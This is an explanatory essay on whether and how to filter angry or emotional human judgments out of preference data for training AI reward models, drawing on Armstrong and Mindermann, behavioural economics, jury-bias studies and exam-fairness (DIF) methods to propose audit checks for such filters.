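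| Rule | Angry 8, then calm 6 | Calm 6, then angry 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Use the latest answer | 6 | 8 |
| Use the calmest answer | 6 | 6 |
| Use the average | 7 | 7 |
| Keep both as a sign of uncertainty | 6 to 8 | 6 to 8 |

**The latest answer** is the best choice when the rater has learned something, like the users who tried out the model's code. Without new information, a later answer isn't necessarily more considered. About half of Keswani and colleagues' participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them or getting tired, and the researchers could not tell which from the choices alone.

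**The calmest answer** is closest to Rawls's rule. Using it means assuming that calm people can judge what matters to someone in a heated state, and the economist George Loewenstein gave reasons to doubt this. He described a "hot–cold empathy gap", in which calm people underestimate how strongly pain, fear or anger would affect them, and people in a heated state struggle to imagine how they will feel once it passes.

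The gap can affect moral judgments. *What Constitutes Torture?* (Nordgren, McDonnell and Loewenstein, 2011) found that people feeling a mild version of the pain an interrogation method causes were more likely to call the method torture. A further experiment suggested that this was because comfortable people underestimated how much the method would hurt, not because people in pain exaggerated it.

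This is a serious objection to always preferring the calm answer, but it doesn't justify trusting every angry rater. The people in those experiments were feeling the same kind of pain they were judging. A rater who is angry after arguing with her partner hasn't learned from that what it is like to miss two months' pay, so her calm answer may well be better. A rater who is upset because her own wages are late is in a much better position to understand the cook, and her calm answer might leave out what she understood.

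Averaging the two ratings evens out ordinary inconsistency, so it is a sensible default when there is no known reason why the rating changed. But if anger added two points to Monday's rating, averaging removes only one of them.

**Keeping both answers** loses the least information if the company also records the rater's state each time. If it trains only on one label favoring each draft, the reward model will learn that she considers the drafts equally good, whether she has no preference or cares a great deal and is torn. With her state recorded, designers can look for patterns, such as raters who want prosecution whenever wage theft is on their minds.

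The company could also show the annotator both answers and ask which one she stands by. Keswani and colleagues similarly suggest that designers point out inconsistencies to people who weigh many considerations in every case. If the annotator has authority over the question, asking her is the fairest option, because it leaves the decision with her. The company shouldn't tell her which answer it thinks anger affected, and it should let her say that she is unsure. But she will probably be calm when she decides, so the empathy gap could still influence her choice.

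### When a second answer is worth its cost

If the company wants to know what a group of people thinks, it usually learns more by asking someone new. With n raters who each answer k times, the variance of the group's average rating is

B/n + W/(nk)

where B is the variance between raters' usual answers and W is the variance of one rater's answers from day to day. If B is 3 and W is 1, asking 100 people once gives a variance of 0.04. Asking 50 people twice also takes 100 answers but gives 0.07, because the second answers reveal nothing about people the company hasn't asked.

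A second answer from the annotator is more useful when the company needs *her* view, such as when the system is her personal assistant, she is giving testimony, or she has authority over the question. The company also needs second answers to measure how much anger shifts judgments.

Even then, her second answer has to be able to change something. If four calm raters all pick the milder draft, the majority stays the same whatever she says. If they split two against two, her choice decides it. Re-asking her is then worthwhile when

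q × L > c

where q is the chance that her second answer corrects a wrong result, L is the cost of leaving that result wrong, and c is the cost of asking.

Keswani and colleagues paid $12 an hour for sessions of about 22 minutes, or roughly 7 cents per comparison. Re-asking one angry rater and one calm one therefore costs about 15 cents, and both raters have to be found again. If anger accounts for six changes in every 100 angry answers, q is 0.06, and re-asking is worth the money when a wrong result would cost more than about $2.40. If only 40% of the raters flagged as angry are actually angry, the threshold rises to about $6.

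A wrong label on one pair of drafts among thousands rarely does that much damage, so the company should normally spend the 15 cents on two new raters. But a principle such as "employers who hold back wages should face prosecution" affects far more cases. If someone proposed it while angry and her vote could decide whether the company adopts it, the company should ask her again.

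## How a filter can carry its designers' moral views

Even if the company re-asked the annotator so often that it could predict her choice in any case and any mood, it still wouldn't know which choices reflect her values and which are errors. A filter for emotion has to separate the two, and the designers can't learn how from her choices alone.

### Why choices can't separate values from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They describe a person with two parts. One is a reward function, R, which records how much she values each action in each situation. The other is a planner, p, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all her reasoning, including her biases and lapses. Her behaviour, π, is what the planner produces from the values:

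p(R) = π

An observer sees only a person's behaviour, π, and has to work out both their planner, p, and their values, R. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any behaviour and any values, some planner would produce that behaviour from those values. To prove it, they imagine a planner that ignores values and always produces π, which is compatible with any values, including ones that favour wage theft. They assume the observer already knows how the person would act in every situation, so collecting more labels wouldn't help.

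In the wage case, suppose the annotator picks the harsher draft 60% of the time when she is calm and 80% when she is angry. Two models fit these rates equally well. The values and pushes below are in log-odds, as in the earlier choice model.

| | Anger distorts her judgment | She values punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Extra value of the harsher draft to her | 0.41 | 1.39 |
| Push when she is calm | 0 | −0.98 |
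| Push when she is angry | +0.98 | 0 |
| Predicted choice of the harsher draft, calm | 60% | 60% |
| Predicted choice of the harsher draft, angry | 80% | 80% |
| What a system learns after removing the push | 60% | 80% |

In the first model, anger makes her judge more harshly than her values support. In the second, she wants wage thieves punished, but when she is calm she underestimates how much that matters. A company that accepted the second model would filter out her calm judgments.

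Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair of values and planner. In any reasonable programming language, they show, three absurd explanations are about as short as any that fit:

- She values nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour anyway.
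- She values doing exactly what she does, and never makes a mistake.
- She values avoiding exactly what she does, and always fails.

Every sensible explanation has an opposite that is about equally simple, because reversing both the values and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. The company therefore can't use a preference for simplicity even to determine whether the annotator wants the restaurant owner punished or let off.

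Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. A full account of someone's errors has to explain, for example, why an irrelevant number changes what she would pay for chocolate more than what she would pay for wine. The account also depends on who writes it. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Any division of behaviour into values and errors therefore contains information about "the cultural background of the decomposer".

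The theorem shows that a filter needs at least one of what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about values or good reasoning that observation can't supply. They don't think this makes the task hopeless. People often agree when they judge one another's preferences and mistakes, so they must share many such assumptions. Some assumptions can also be more plausible than others. For example, if a cat walks across the annotator's keyboard and selects a draft, nobody would take the selection as the annotator's moral view. But people who disagree about punishment are less likely to share the assumptions a filter needs.

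A scan of an angry annotator's brain could settle the matter only if the company knew how to interpret it. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who stays in a hand of poker against Bob. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his are better. Knowing the procedure she follows could show which explanation is right, but only if you also know what each part of the procedure represents.

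### Deciding what shouldn't matter

Armstrong gives a more familiar example in an online essay, *Normative assumptions*. In experiments, people offer less for a product after hearing a low random number than after hearing a high one. Armstrong then imagines a seller who either insults or compliments the buyer, and he expects that the complimented buyers would pay more. In a third version, the seller again insults or compliments the buyer, but the exchange is broadcast to the world.

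In all three versions, something other than the product changes the price. Armstrong calls the effect of the random number a bias and the effect of the public insult perfectly rational, and he places the private insult somewhere in between. He thinks we draw these distinctions because public humiliation is connected to things we care about and a random number isn't. Calling an influence a bias partly means saying that it shouldn't matter, which is the kind of moral judgment Berker found in Singer's argument.

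The annotator might raise her penalty by a point because of a high case number on her screen, an argument with her partner or an insult from her own boss. Nearly everyone would remove the effect of the case number, and most would probably remove the effect of the argument. People would disagree about the insult, which might have made her unfair to employers or taught her something about how they treat staff.

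One way to build a filter is to have people label which angry statements anger has distorted, and then train the filter on those labels. Armstrong objects to a similar plan for detecting lies and biases because the labels would also be human opinions. If one group speaks and another labels, the plan uses the labelers' biases to assess the speakers' biases.

Suppose a panel of restaurant owners and a panel of cooks label the same 100 angry statements about wage theft. The owners mark 60 as distorted and the cooks mark 20. A filter trained on either panel's labels could agree with that panel almost perfectly, but this agreement wouldn't show which panel was right, as with emotion detectors.

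Armstrong suggests teaching a system to recognise important emotions and the stories people tell about themselves before it interprets their statements. He admits that this also relies on human labels. He expects it to be more stable than letting the system find its own categories, but he offers no test of that.

### The strongest attempt at a neutral rule

Economists face the same problem when someone's choices conflict. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to solve it without guessing what people truly prefer. Roughly, they count option x as better for a person than option y only if she never chooses y when x is available. The annotator sometimes picks each draft, so this rule doesn't rank them. Bernheim and Rangel accept that some options will stay unranked, but they also let an analyst reduce the number by excluding some choices from the evidence.

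The analyst may delete a choice when the person misunderstood what she was choosing between. She may have overlooked an option, forgotten a relevant fact or wrongly predicted what would follow. The evidence of her misunderstanding must come from something other than the choice itself. In one of their examples, someone picks x when he hears both options described, but y when part of the description is in writing. If it turns out that the room was too dark to read in, the choice of x is the better guide. They also mention American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. The visitors don't want to be hit by a car, but they failed to check for traffic from the right.

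To apply this rule, the company could ask the annotator what the milder draft recommended. Both drafts recommend back pay, so if she says the milder one let the owner keep the money, she has misread it, and the company could delete her choice. If she describes both drafts correctly and still wants prosecution, her choice stays, however angry she is. Rawls's rule would exclude her either way. The economists' rule would also exclude a calm rater who skimmed the drafts.

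This rule is much better than excluding everyone who is upset, but people may still dispute the judgments needed to apply it. Bernheim and Rangel need to separate the options from the circumstances of the choice, and they concede that analysts may draw that line differently. They treat hunger as part of what makes an option good or bad for someone, and their framework allows the same for moods. That makes sense for a snack, since food is worth more to a hungry person, but less sense for the wage case, because the annotator's mood hardly changes what the owner deserves. Still, if her mood comes from what he did to the cook, someone could reasonably answer that the mood is part of how she understands the case.

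A second difficulty arises when there is no hard evidence of a misunderstanding. Bernheim and Rangel would let analysts treat a situation as "provisionally suspect" if reasonable people tend to agree that it doesn't suit careful thought, and then check how much the results depend on excluding it. A designer who distrusts anger would immediately treat it as suspect, which would restore most of Rawls's rule.

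Letting the annotator choose between her own two answers doesn't avoid the difficulty either. Bernheim and Rangel point out that a choice between choices is just another choice, and that ranking it above the others is arbitrary. She might decide on a calm Thursday that her calm answer should stand, but she might have decided the opposite on Monday. The company therefore can't claim that her latest choice has revealed her true values.

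### The rational agent inside the rater

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object to a wider family of methods that treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. They argue that this assumes an inner rational agent with consistent preferences about everything, trapped in a psychological shell of habit, attention and emotion that interferes with its choices. Nobody has observed such an agent, and Infante and colleagues complain that economists who rely on it never explain how it reasons.

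They illustrate the problem with a man called Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is more prominent on a cafeteria counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited information, attention, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows everything about the health effects of fruit and the pleasure of cake, but this may not settle which is better overall. If it doesn't, he makes no mistake by taking the one that catches his eye. Removing all of Joe's errors might therefore leave his choices as dependent on the counter display as before.

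The annotator could be in the same position. With perfect information and attention, she might find that good reasons support any penalty from 6 to 8, and that her feelings determine which one she picks. In that case, her 8 isn't a distorted version of a true 6. Infante and colleagues describe a similar case from a real experiment, in which workers chose free snacks a week ahead. They picked unhealthy snacks more often in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, than after lunch. The time of day seems a poor reason to choose differently, but that doesn't show whether the apple or the Mars bar was the right choice.

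This criticism applies only loosely to Bernheim and Rangel, who define welfare by choices and say they don't know people's underlying aims, though Infante and colleagues call Bernheim and Rangel's method "similar to preference purification". The criticism applies more directly to a company that subtracts a point from the annotator's 8 and records 7 as what she really thinks, because she never gave that answer.

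Infante and colleagues would accept a more modest description. A company could say that it adjusts inconsistent data to fit the model it needs, which they call regularisation, without claiming to have corrected anyone's errors. The arithmetic would be the same, but the company would have to defend the adjustment as its own decision.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the method, arguing that it needs no inner agent if rationality means that a person's attitudes fit together, whatever process produced them. In *On the Econ within* (2016), a reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, Infante and colleagues acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they had criticized. They also accept that some choices are clear mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity.

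Requiring consistency in the wage case would rule out giving the same conduct both an 8 and a 6, but it wouldn't determine which rating the annotator should change. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* finds a related divide among economists. Some infer what is good for people by requiring preferences that don't vary with context, while others start from the principle that consumers are sovereign. The company faces the same choice when a rater stands by both of her answers.

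### Whose anger sounds like a reason

Designers' views of other people can also affect a filter. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes what she calls testimonial injustice, in which a listener gives a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice about her identity. In one of Fricker's examples, from *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, Marge rightly suspects Ripley of killing Dickie Greenleaf, but Dickie's father dismisses her suspicion as female intuition.

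Peter-Hagene and Salerno (2015), in *One angry woman*, tested whether anger affects men's and women's influence differently. Students read evidence from the real trial of a man accused of killing his wife, chose a verdict and then discussed it online with what they thought were five other jurors. The researchers had scripted all five so that four always agreed with the student and one always disagreed.

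The dissenter was called JasonS for half the students and AliciaS for the other half, but the arguments were identical. From the second round onwards, the dissenter expressed anger, fear or no emotion. The angry messages included lines such as "Seriously, this just makes me angry". The researchers measured how confident the students were in their own verdicts over seven rounds.

| The dissenter's emotion | JasonS | AliciaS |
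|---|---|---|
| None | No change in students' confidence | No change |
| Fear | No change | No change |
| Anger | Students became less confident | Students became more confident |

Jason's anger made students doubt themselves even though they were in a five-to-one majority, while Alicia's identical anger made them surer that she was wrong. Male and female students reacted the same way. Their ratings suggested that this happened because anger made Jason seem more credible and Alicia more emotional.

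*Expressing anger increases male jurors influence but decreases female jurors influence* (The Jury Expert, 2016), the researchers' own account for trial lawyers, links this result to earlier findings that people attribute a woman's emotion to her character and a man's to his situation. A labeller who thinks this way would say that the case made the man angry but that the woman is an angry person. If a filter depends on the source of an emotion, training it on those labels could lead it to keep his testimony and discount hers, even though they said the same thing.

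The experiment tested students' confidence in a staged online discussion, so it doesn't show how labellers would treat real testimony. But the problem may not be limited to women. *Women and African Americans are less influential when they express anger* (Salerno, Peter-Hagene and Jay, 2019) extended the mock-jury method to race. *Closing with Emotion*, a summary of research on angry lawyers, mentions some evidence that a woman loses less credibility if she explains why she is angry, but an annotator who only clicks on an answer can't give an explanation.

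### A quality filter that favoured wealthier areas

Researchers have measured a parallel in the filters that select text for training language models. The web contains a lot of junk, so OpenAI used a filter to choose pages for GPT-3. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt that filter from OpenAI's description. They trained a program to distinguish books, Wikipedia and popular web articles from randomly chosen web pages. The program then scored other texts higher the more they resembled the books, Wikipedia and popular articles.

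Gururangan and colleagues applied the filter to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher on average. The individual effects were modest, with scores about one percentage point higher where home values were twice as high or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 points greater. Together, the school and area characteristics explained 14% of the variation between schools. The filter had no information about income or location, so these differences in score came from the writing alone.

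Its scores also did not match other ideas of quality. Articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same, while prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction. Among the students' opinion pieces, those containing "I", "we" or "you" scored about 5 points lower, even after the researchers accounted for topic and length. A filter with that bias would put the cook at a disadvantage when he writes "I worked for two months and he never paid me".

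The filter dates from 2020, and the newspapers weren't a random sample, so the numbers may not hold for newer filters or other kinds of writing. It also wasn't designed to detect emotion. But Gururangan and colleagues cite research on a cruder method, closer to an emotion filter, that deletes any document containing certain bad words. That method disproportionately removed text by and about minority groups. A filter that treated swearing as a sign of anger could well do the same.

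### A rule that mentions no group

An emotion filter can change a result in this way even if it detects anger perfectly. Suppose 100 restaurant workers and 100 office workers vote on the principle that employers who hold back wages should face prosecution. Seventy restaurant workers and 30 office workers approve. The company then removes everyone who was angry while voting, which is 40% of the restaurant workers and 10% of the office workers. Within each group, angry and calm people approve equally often.

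| | Restaurant workers | Office workers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Approved | 70 | 30 | 100 (50%) |
| Removed as angry | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Remaining | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Remaining who approved | 42 | 27 | 69 (46%) |

Approval falls from 50% to 46%. If the company adopts principles that at least half of the voters approve, the filter has reversed the decision. The rule doesn't mention restaurant workers, but it cuts their share of the counted votes from 50% to 40%. Anger hadn't changed anyone's vote in this example, so the filter had no distortion to remove. Giving the angry votes half weight would lower approval only to about 48%.

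The effect would be larger if the angriest restaurant workers were the most in favor of prosecution, which seems likely when wage theft made them angry. If 35 of the 40 removed had approved, overall approval would fall to 41%. Removing only people with incidental anger might not solve the problem either. People with insecure jobs or long commutes may arrive angry more often and may have different views on wages. A detector that made more errors for one group would add to the imbalance.

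A designer could write this rule in good faith without ever having thought about restaurant workers. A designer who opposed the principle could also choose the rule deliberately, call it quality control, and produce a dataset that looks identical.

### Using no filter is a choice too

A defender of filters can reply that unfiltered data aren't neutral. Keeping every judgment at full weight means assuming that each choice accurately expresses the person's values, which is the second of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations. Gururangan and colleagues also accept that some selection of training text is inevitable.

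Using no filter also favours whoever judges in the strongest emotional state, at least if emotion pushes people further towards one side. Suppose 100 raters lean towards the harsher draft in the wage case and another 100 lean towards the milder one. When everyone is calm, 60% of the first camp and 40% of the second pick the harsher draft, which is 50% of all raters. Then an online campaign enrages the first camp just before the session, and 80% of its members pick the harsher draft. The overall share rises to 60%, although the second camp's choices haven't changed. Anyone who knew the company kept all angry judgments would have a reason to run such a campaign.

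This is a good reply to the idea that leaving the data alone avoids moral choices. It doesn't show that filtering is better, because the campaign might have told raters something true about what happens to unpaid cooks. The comparison also depends on how much anger shifts judgments. If anger had the average effect that Landy and Goodwin found for disgust, about 64% of the enraged camp would pick the harsher draft and the total would be 52%. That is an error of at most two percentage points, half the change the filter caused among the restaurant and office workers.

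## Checking a filter for hidden moral choices

Suppose the company's designers want to discount angry judgments, and a reviewer from outside the team has to approve or reject their filter. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that every filter needs at least one moral assumption, so the reviewer can't ask for a filter without any. He can find out what this filter assumes, whom it favours and whether the raters agree with it. He should run the checks below in order, starting before the designers have seen which verdicts the filter would remove.

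### Fix the rule first

The designers write down which emotion the filter targets, how they measure it, the cut-off score, and what happens to judgments above it. They also write down the pass marks for the later checks and give the reviewer a dated copy. If they need data to choose the cut-off, they use a file that contains raters' anger scores but not their verdicts.

Without this step, designers can choose a cut-off because they like its result, perhaps without realising it. Suppose 53% of raters support a principle. Support falls to 51% if the filter removes everyone with an anger score above 8, to 49% if the cut-off is 6, and to 50% if it is 4. All three cut-offs sound reasonable, and a designer who dislikes the principle will probably find the arguments for 6 convincing.

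*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) is a good example to follow. It studies test questions that suit some families of language models better than others. Its annotators saw only each question's text and a random identifier. A feature of the questions counted as a finding only if both annotators' labels showed a difference in the same direction. The difference also had to be statistically significant after correcting for testing ten features, reach a minimum size and appear in at least three of five benchmarks. The researchers labelled an analysis they added later as exploratory.

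The filter fails this check if no dated copy of its rule exists, or if the designers moved the cut-off after seeing the verdicts. The check can't detect a rule that was biased from the start. A designer who knows that restaurant workers are often angry can write a rule that excludes them and date it correctly.

### Run mirrored cases

A mirrored pair is two statements that express the same anger about opposite verdicts. One might read "I'm furious that anyone would let this owner off" and the other "I'm furious that anyone would prosecute this owner". If the filter gives the first statement less weight, it is responding to the verdict as well as the anger. People on both sides of the question should write the pairs, and other people should check, with the verdicts blanked out, that the two statements sound equally angry.

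In *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models*, Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on their own laboratory's model, which scores how positive a Polish text is from 0 to 100. They gave it politicians' names, alone and in otherwise identical sentences. When the names appeared alone, Civic Coalition politicians scored 5.8 points higher than those from the ruling United Right, after the researchers adjusted for gender. When the researchers removed texts mentioning these politicians from the human-labelled training data and retrained the model, the gap fell to about 1.6 points. They concluded that some bias remained, but 22 names are too few to be sure whether it did.

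Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a larger test that compares a chatbot's answers to 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides. Judging whether two answers are equally good is difficult, and human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, one model used as a grader sometimes rated a pair as even-handed even though one of the answers hadn't engaged with the request. The weights a filter assigns are easier to compare because they are numbers.

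### A mirrored test with numbers

Suppose the company tests its filter on 600 mirrored pairs about punishing employers. The filter passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two sides' discount rates lies within 5 percentage points of zero. The counts are invented.

| What the filter did | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Kept both statements | 330 |
| Discounted both | 180 |
| Discounted only the statement for prosecution | 63 |
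| Discounted only the statement against it | 27 |

The filter discounted 243 of the statements for prosecution (40.5%) and 207 of those against it (34.5%). The six-point difference comes entirely from the 90 pairs in which it treated the two statements differently. If b and c are the two counts for those pairs and n is the total, the standard error is

√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n = √( 90 − 36²/600 ) / 600 ≈ 1.6 points

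The confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 9.1 points, so the filter fails.

If the test had used only 50 pairs, the filter might have discounted only the statement for prosecution in five pairs and only the statement against it in two. The difference would still be six points, but the interval would run from about −4 to 16. A reviewer who rejected filters only for statistically significant differences would have approved this one, but it would fail under the company's pass mark because the test wouldn't have ruled out a large bias.

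This strictness means fair filters can fail too. For example, a filter might favour neither side but treat the two statements differently, at random, in 15% of pairs. It would pass about three times in four with 600 pairs, less than half the time with 400 and almost never with 200. The company would need about 2,900 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as two points.

Pairs on the same topic also provide less information than unrelated ones. Anthropic's 1,350 pairs covered 150 topics, or nine per topic. If results within a topic correlated at 0.1 (an invented figure), the pairs would provide about as much information as 750 independent ones, according to the Kish formula used earlier for clustered raters.

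A filter that fails the mirrored test treats statements differently depending on their verdict, but it may be right to do so. If the owner did withhold the wages, anger at him meets Srinivasan's conditions for apt anger, while anger at the people who want to prosecute him may not. A filter designed to keep only apt anger would therefore treat the two statements differently on purpose. The designers can then no longer call the filter quality control, and the reviewer has to decide whether the company may build that moral view into its data.

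The test also can't find a problem in a filter that doesn't use the verdict. A filter based only on the anger score a rater gives before work would always pass, even if it removed far more restaurant workers than office workers.

### Count how much weight each group keeps

Next, the company checks for that problem by adding up the weight each group's judgments keep after filtering and dividing by the number of judgments the group made. It does the same for raters who share a viewpoint, such as those who chose the harsher draft. In the earlier vote on prosecuting employers, restaurant workers' judgments kept 60% of their weight and office workers' kept 90%.

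A gap like this could mean either that one group really was angrier or that the filter treats equally angry people differently. Exam designers have a similar problem when boys do better than girls on a question, so they test for differential item functioning (DIF). A question shows DIF if equally able people from two groups have different chances of answering it correctly.

Briggs demonstrates the method in *Differential Item Functioning* on a 31-question maths test taken by 755 female and 745 male students. On one question, 30% of the female students and 36% of the male students answered correctly, but the gap nearly disappeared when he compared students with similar total scores. On another, the figures were 16% and 28%, and the gap remained after the same comparison, with male students' odds of a correct answer 1.86 times those of female students with similar scores.

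To apply the method to a filter, the company uses anger in place of ability, and a judgment the filter keeps in place of a correct answer. It sorts judgments into bands by how angry the rater was and compares the groups within each band. In this invented example, each group made 400 judgments.

| Anger band | Office workers' judgments kept | Restaurant workers' judgments kept |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 285 of 300 (95%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
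| High | 60 of 100 (60%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |
| Both | 345 of 400 (86%) | 210 of 400 (53%) |

The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the bands into a single odds ratio:

α = Σ( A × D / N ) / Σ( B × C / N )

In each band, A and B are the office workers' kept and discounted judgments, C and D are the restaurant workers' kept and discounted judgments, and N is the total. Here α is (7.1 + 27) / (3.4 + 12), or about 2.2. This means the odds of being kept were about 2.2 times as high for an office worker's judgment as for one from an equally angry restaurant worker. If the filter had kept restaurant workers' judgments at the office workers' rate in each band, it would have kept 69% of them. So about half of the 34-point gap comes from restaurant workers being angry more often, and the rest from the filter treating equal anger differently.

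The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American exam organisation, converts α to a scale with the formula Δ = −2.35 ln α. It treats a Δ of less than 1 in either direction as negligible, and one of more than 1.5 as a reason to drop the question unless experts can justify it. The filter's Δ is about −1.9, so it would fail. But a Δ inside the limit doesn't prove fairness. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that ETS's rule for large DIF often missed it even in large samples, so a limit of 1 would be safer for a filter.

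Small groups make the results unreliable. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025), a study of exam questions, left out any question with fewer than 100 people in either group. A company could use the same minimum, but it should report smaller groups as untested, not as having passed. Testing many groups leads to false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, 40 comparisons will produce about two. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* warns that when a test flags only about 5% of questions, many of the flags may be false.

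The result also depends on how the company measures anger. Briggs points out that if every question on a test is biased against a group, matching people by total score can't reveal the bias. Similarly, if the filter's detector overestimates restaurant workers' anger, matching raters on its scores would hide the error. The company should match them on a separate measure, such as their own reports of how angry they are, though those can be biased too.

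Even a perfect result on the matched comparison wouldn't show that the filter is fair, because a group that is angry more often still loses more influence, as in the earlier vote. The reviewer therefore also needs to know the total weight each group lost.

### Retrain at several weights

The company next trains the reward model five times, weighting angry judgments at 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%. It then compares which draft each version prefers in the same set of pairs and lists every preference that changes. In the invented results below, 150 calm raters and 50 angry ones judged each pair, and the model prefers a draft if more than half of the weighted labels favour it.

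| Draft | Full weight | Half weight | Zero weight | Preference changes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a tenant to demand her deposit back | 77% | 77% | 76% | No weight |
| Tells the cook to go to the press | 53% | 49% | 44% | 0.6 |
| Tells the cook to hear the owner's explanation first | 48% | 51% | 56% | 0.69 |

The last column is the most useful for a reviewer. The filter doesn't affect what the model learns about deposits, but whether the model sends the cook to the press depends on whether an angry judgment has above or below 0.6 times the weight of a calm one. If the designers chose 0.5 because it sounded moderate, they decided that moral question without meaning to.

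A filter is meant to change some preferences, so a change alone doesn't mean it has failed. It fails if contested values depend on the weight and the designers have no evidence for the weight they chose. Training results also vary by chance, so the company should train each version a few times. If retraining at full weight changes three preferences in 100, four changes after filtering are little evidence that the filter had an effect.

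This check covers only the drafts on the list and can't show which weight is right. It also misses anger that every rater shares, because changing the weight then has no effect.

### Ask raters for their own rules

So far the reviewer has compared the filter only with itself. Raters may also have views on what the filter should discount, so before showing them any cases, the company asks in which states they would want their own judgments discounted. It then compares their answers with the designers' rule, as in this invented example.

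| Rater's state | Raters who want it discounted | Designers' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Angry about something at home | 72% | Discount |
| Angry about the case | 18% | Discount |
| Very tired | 81% | Keep |
| Delighted by a flattering answer | 55% | Keep |

The designers agree with most raters only about anger that raters bring from home. The company should also apply each rater's own rule to her judgments and report how the results change, because a majority shouldn't decide how much the other 18% trust their own anger.

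Armstrong has proposed something similar for value learning in general. He would assemble a person's values from many small preferences, then raise or lower the weight of each according to her meta-preferences, which are her preferences about her preferences. If the annotator wishes she were less vindictive, the system would give less weight to her desire to see the restaurant owner suffer. A weak meta-preference wouldn't necessarily override a strong ordinary one. Armstrong also wants designers to notice when they overrule someone's meta-preferences with their own judgment, though he thinks they may have to because few people have thought much about such questions.

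The main objection is that people are also in some mood when they state a meta-preference, so the annotator's calm and angry rules may conflict just as her verdicts did. The company can at least measure the problem by asking the same raters for their rules on calm and angry days. If the rules differ, it should report both. Armstrong himself says that preferences about their own weight remain an unsolved problem.

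*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* objects more broadly that what people say about how to reason about their values would often be disastrous if a system acted on it. That is a serious problem for an AI meant to act on someone's complete values, but it matters less here because the company only compares the raters' rules with its own and doesn't have to adopt them. Asking people about a preference could also create it. Armstrong acknowledges this and suggests short hypothetical questions that disturb the person's state as little as possible.

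### What to publish

Outsiders can't repeat any of these checks without details that researchers often leave out. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers. The papers often reported how researchers recruited annotators and how much the annotators labelled, but often omitted the annotators' training, pay and backgrounds, and how the researchers settled disagreements. None of the seven headings in their audit covers how annotators felt. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write that preference datasets usually lack records of breaks and workload.

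A company that uses an emotion filter should publish:

- the dated rule, every later change and the reason for it
- how it measured emotion, and who labelled the data used to train any detector
- the mirrored pairs, the pass mark and the full counts
- the weight kept by each group and viewpoint, before and after matching for anger
- the values that change at each weight, including zero
- the raters' own rules, and where the designers overruled them.

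The company shouldn't publish individual raters' moods, which could identify people and harm them at work. An independent auditor could check those records in private. The company should also tell raters that the filter exists, because otherwise they can't object to it.

### When a filter fails

The right remedy depends on which check the filter failed. If it failed the mirrored test because a detector treats verdicts as signs of anger, the company can limit the filter to incidental emotion, for example by using only the anger a rater reports before she sees a case. The filter would then no longer respond to her verdict or discount her anger at the owner.

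If the filter reduces one group's weight too much, the company can keep the angry raters and ask them again, along with a random sample of calm ones. This costs more, but the restaurant workers stay in the data and can change their own answers. It is also the better choice when raters have authority over the question.

Neither remedy helps when the disagreement is about whether anger at the case should count at all. The company should then keep both results and report that 53% of raters prefer the draft about the press when angry judgments count fully, and 44% do when those judgments are excluded. Whoever is responsible for the system's values can openly choose between them, or have the system present both options to the cook.

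If the designers change the filter, the reviewer should test it again on new mirrored pairs and new judgments. The designers will have seen the old results and could adjust the filter to pass the same test without making it any fairer.
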